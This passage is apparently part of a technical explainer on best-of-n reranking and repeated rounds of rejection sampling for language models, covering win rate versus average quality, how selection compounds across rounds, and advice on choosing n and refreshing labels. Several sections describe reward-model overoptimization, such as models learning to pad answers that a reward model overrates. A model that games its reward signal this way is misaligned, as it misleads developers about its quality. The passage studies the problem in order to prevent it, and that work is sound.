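Measured differences are small. Huang and colleagues compared their cautious rule with best-of-8,192 on three tasks with four reward models, using the language model Phi-3-Mini. Their rule had the higher average in eight of the twelve cases, but only one difference was clearly larger than the margin of error. In that case, their rule improved GSM8K accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. They also tuned their own rule but did not tune n for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block say that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better, in accuracy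 or in the number of samples it needed.

For answers that are either right or wrong, it doesn't matter whether we measure accuracy or win rate, because selection that raises accuracy from p to a gives a win rate of 1/2 + (a − p)/2. Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts that a tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for such tasks.

For other tasks, win rate and average quality can rank systems differently. Suppose one system always returns a response at the 90th percentile of quality. Another returns one at the 99th percentile 95% of the time, and otherwise returns a harmful response that loses every comparison. The second has the higher win rate, 94% against 90%. But if a harmful response is 50 standard deviations below average, the second system's average quality is −0.29, compared with 1.28 for the first.

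Win rate suits casual chat and creative writing, where people can say which response they prefer but not by how much, and where a bad response does little harm. Average quality suits work in which some mistakes are far more harmful than others, such as medical advice or code that runs without review. For such work, a developer should choose n or a cautious rule by measuring average quality on a scale that reflects how harmful the worst mistakes are.

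## Selecting training data over repeated rounds

With reranking, a developer must generate n responses every time someone uses the product. With rejection sampling, the developer selects the best responses to many prompts once, then fine-tunes the language model on them. If the training works perfectly, one response from the new model is as good as the best of n from the old one. The developer can then repeat the procedure with the new model. This changes how selective the developer can safely be, because the selection in each round affects which responses are available in the next.

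### How developers sample and filter

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes five successive versions. Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth, then added reinforcement learning. In each round, it sampled responses from its latest 70-billion-parameter model and used its best reward model to select the top response to each prompt. It trained its smaller models on the same selected responses. At first, each version learned only from its predecessor's responses, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming verse. Meta fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data.

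*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt in each of six rounds, with new human preference labels collected every round.

Work from 2026 often uses fewer attempts per question. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for physical agents, and *SlimSearcher* (2026), on web-search agents, both report four. Four is also the default for coding problems in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026). *C2* (2026) uses a reward model to pick the best of eight. Selecting with its improved reward model instead of a weaker one raised the fine-tuned model's win rate on two chat benchmarks by about two points, so better scoring helps in training as well as in reranking.

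A small n can be enough when answers are either right or wrong, because the filter accepts any right answer. A larger n mostly increases the number of prompts that yield a training example. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), on recommendation systems, eight attempts at each of 6,000 prompts produced an acceptable response to only 32% of them. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) saves compute by drawing one response per question and adding 8 or 32 more, depending on the model, only where the first reaches the wrong verdict. A second score then ranks the correct responses by how well their quotations match the source. That score produced a tie on 71% of the questions with a correct response.

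Other filters control which prompts the model learns from. *SlimSearcher* drops questions that the model always or never solves, and *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on weather reporting, keeps at most two responses per question so that easy questions don't dominate. When Meta kept only code responses with a perfect score from an LLM judge, benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many hard prompts. Meta fixed this by revising responses to the hardest prompts until they passed.

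Developers also filter responses from stronger models. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports keeping 58% of 2.3 million candidate reasoning examples, which is less selective than best-of-2. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes discarding reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens when selecting data for NVIDIA's latest models, while *Zephyrus-R1* describes favoring shorter responses when other things are equal. Besides teaching the task, data selected by these rules trains the model toward longer or shorter responses.

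### What one round leaves for the next

Suppose a developer draws 160 responses to a prompt and keeps the top tenth by reward. If the scores are normally distributed, those responses have 17% of the original score variance. A validity of 0.50 in the full pool then drops to about 0.23 among the responses kept, by the range restriction formula.

Reranking the survivors with the same reward model therefore gains little. Choosing the best of four survivors raises quality by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for best-of-4 in the original pool. The developer could have had the same gain by keeping fewer responses in the first pass, since both passes use the same scores. The spread in quality among the survivors is still 89% as large as before, but a developer needs a different scorer to find the better ones.

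Fresh responses from the retrained model are more useful. Fine-tuning doesn't make the model copy the survivors exactly, so some of the lost variance returns. If half returns, the validity recovers to 0.40 and best-of-16 gains 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 in the first round. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, can restore more variety. When Meta sampled 10 to 100 responses from its trained model, the top reward was highest at a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3. The variety may still run out after enough rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that in an idealised version of this loop, the average reward rises while its variance shrinks to zero.

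The recovery to 0.40 depends on the reward model scoring the new responses as accurately as the old ones. Meta collected new comparisons before each round because a reward model can quickly become less accurate on a new model's responses.

### How a small n becomes a large one

*Best-of-n distillation* trains a model so that its single responses follow the same distribution as the responses best-of-n selects. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) does this by minimising a mixture of two KL divergences. One penalises the model for missing kinds of response that best-of-n would return, and the other penalises it for producing kinds that best-of-n wouldn't. An iterative version repeatedly updates the reference model that training improves on. Gemma models trained this way did better on several benchmarks than models trained with other methods that use human feedback.

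If distillation worked perfectly and the reward model stayed the same, the selection in successive rounds would multiply:

1. Rank the original model's possible responses by reward from 0 to 1, as in the derivation of the KL formula. The best of n falls below rank u only if all n responses do, which has probability uⁿ. After one round, this is the distribution of the new model's single responses.
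2. The best of n responses from the new model falls below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u raised to the power n². After k rounds the power is n^k.

Four rounds of best-of-16 are then equivalent to a single selection from 65,536 responses, slightly more than the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. A developer who chose n = 16 because the reward model was trustworthy at that n would far exceed it by the second round, when the combined selection is equivalent to best-of-256.

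The earlier padding example, in which the reward model overrates the 1% of responses that are padded, shows how much this can matter.

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent n | Padded responses | Average quality (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 9% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 256 | 41% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 83% | −0.49 |

The multiplied n is only a rough guide because fine-tuning is imperfect. A model may pick up less of the selected behaviour than the multiplied n suggests, but it may also learn a general habit of padding and apply it to prompts where it never padded before.

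### Why errors accumulate in training

A bad response picked by reranking affects only one user's answer, but one that enters the training data can influence every later response, including the candidates for the next round of selection.

Random errors in the reward model's scores do less damage to training than errors in a consistent direction. If the reward model sometimes picks an answer that is too long and sometimes one that is too short, those errors largely cancel over thousands of prompts. But the model being trained learns whatever the selected responses have in common, including any consistent error.

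*CacheRL* (2026), a paper on agents that call software tools, describes a case in which the selected responses shared a feature that came from the pool of candidates. The developers kept 673 responses whose answers GPT-5 had rated at least 3 out of 5. These averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data, because the pool excluded runs with more than five calls. Training on them alone cut the model's rate of tool calling from 83% to 52%. Training on them together with the original data restored tool use and kept the improvement in answers.

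*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes repeated filtering in a linear regression model. In this model, a verifier accepts data that lie close enough to its own estimate of the truth, and the regression is fitted to the accepted data. Filtering reduces random error but introduces the verifier's bias. Over repeated rounds with growing amounts of data, the regression converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

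Suppose a model's answers average 150 words, 250 words would serve readers best, and the filter favours answers of about 300. If each round closes half the remaining distance to 300, the average rises from 150 to 225, 263, 281 and then 291. The answers are closest to the ideal after two rounds and then get worse. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a stricter filter changes the speed of this process but not where it ends. A smaller n would therefore delay the harm but not prevent it, as long as the filter stays the same and the rounds continue.

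### Measured quality from round to round

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator first trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a separate network, the verifier, estimated how real the generator's images looked, and the generator was retrained on the top 10%. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. With the strongest verifier, which had learned from 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The best score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off sooner or even declined, and retraining without a filter made the images much worse. The improvement depended on what the verifier had learned from real images that the generator had never seen.

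In a second experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds, and Yi and colleagues kept the top 12.5% by word overlap with reference summaries. The overlap score rose and then levelled off. Since they used the same score to select and to evaluate, this experiment could not have revealed overoptimization.

The effect of updating the reward model is clearer in reinforcement learning. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they used a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters to label new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new small reward model (the proxy) on the labels, and trained a language model of 410 million parameters against the proxy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed by the fourth round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once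 the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from the original, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having up to four times as many labels. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, which suggests fresh labels are more useful than the same number of old ones. This evidence comes from four runs rather than the usual eight.

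Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the language model and found that restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable. Models that continued from the previous round's result recovered poorly from earlier overoptimization, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds.

These were small models with few labels, and reinforcement learning moved them much further than rejection sampling normally would. Four perfectly distilled rounds of best-of-16 would move a model only about 10 nats. The collapse at 200 nats is therefore a poor guide to rejection sampling, but the advice to pool labels and restart from the original model probably applies to it too.

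Gao and colleagues predicted diminishing returns from refreshing the reward model. If k rounds split a total distance d equally, and the constants in their reinforcement-learning formula stay the same, the final gold score is β·d·log k higher than with a single round. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth adds 0.29βd. The α term doesn't change, so new labels would not remove the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

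### When training leaves less for best-of-n to gain

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found that training a model can conflict with using best-of-n on it afterwards, even when tests check the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning, with the share of tests passed as the reward. They then measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes every test, on 276 held-out problems.

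| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| Training on max@k | 24.8% | 55.3% |

Ordinary training improved the model's single attempts, but making 128 attempts then added 26 points instead of 33. The model had become more confident and its programs less varied, so it almost never found some correct solutions that it used to find occasionally.

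The proposed remedy is to train on *max@k*, the expected highest reward among k responses. Each response gets credit for the highest reward in every group of k that contains it. Suppose four programs receive rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. The best program gets credit for three pairs, each with a maximum of 1. The two worst programs get equal credit because each is in pairs with maxima of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Ordinary training would push the model away from the worst program more strongly than from the second worst. Max@k barely penalizes a risky attempt that fails if another attempt in the group succeeds.

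The drop in pass@128 under ordinary training is about seven problems, and it may depend on the training schedule. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, ordinary training with repeated updates and four passes over the data raised max@128 from 0.598 to 0.627, while training on max@k for one pass reached 0.616. On the original benchmark, longer ordinary training still left max@128 slightly below its starting value.

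The max@k objective makes sense for a product that samples many responses and has reliable tests to choose among them. For a product that shows users a single response, ordinary training did about as well or slightly better on these two benchmarks. With an imperfect reward model, max@k could be risky because it encourages occasional very high scores, whether or not those scores are accurate.

### Choosing n and deciding when to collect labels

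1. *Set a limit on total selection.* Measure quality against n on the original model's responses, and find the largest n at which it is still clearly improving. Treat that as a limit on the product of the n values over all rounds with one reward model. If the limit is 64, use two rounds of best-of-8 or three of best-of-4. Keeping four of 16 responses counts roughly as n = 4. The price of samples will seldom be the tighter limit, since each selected response can improve many later ones.

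2. *For right-or-wrong tasks, choose n for coverage.* If 20% of the answers to a prompt are right, four attempts include a right one 59% of the time and eight do so 83% of the time. Spend extra attempts only on prompts with no accepted answer, and cap the number of responses kept per prompt. If the check sometimes passes wrong answers, the limit on total selection still applies.

3. *Compare what went in with what came out.* Before training, compare the selected responses with random ones for length, format, tool use and difficulty of prompt. If a feature has become more common for no good reason, rebalance the data. Include good responses from earlier rounds so that the model keeps older skills.

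4. *Have people compare the new model with the old one.* Use prompts that were not in the training data. If training passed on a gain of 0.68 standard deviations, the new model should win nearly 70% of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven points either way. Meta got such comparisons at no extra cost by including responses from both models in its next batch of preference labels.

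5. *Measure validity again.* Label a sample of the new model's responses and compare the within-prompt correlation with the value that range restriction predicts. If the validity was 0.50 and the spread of scores has fallen by a quarter, the prediction is 0.40. A measured value of 0.2 from 200 prompts with eight responses each would be strong evidence that the reward model judges the new responses less well.

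6. *Collect new labels when a check fails or the limit runs out.* Stop training if the reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the new model. Have raters compare the latest model's responses, where any feature that the reward model overrates will have become more common. In the padding example, only 2% of random pairs from the original model include a padded response, but 17% do after one round of best-of-16. Retrain the reward model on all the labels, old and new, then go back to the original language model and begin a new count of total selection.
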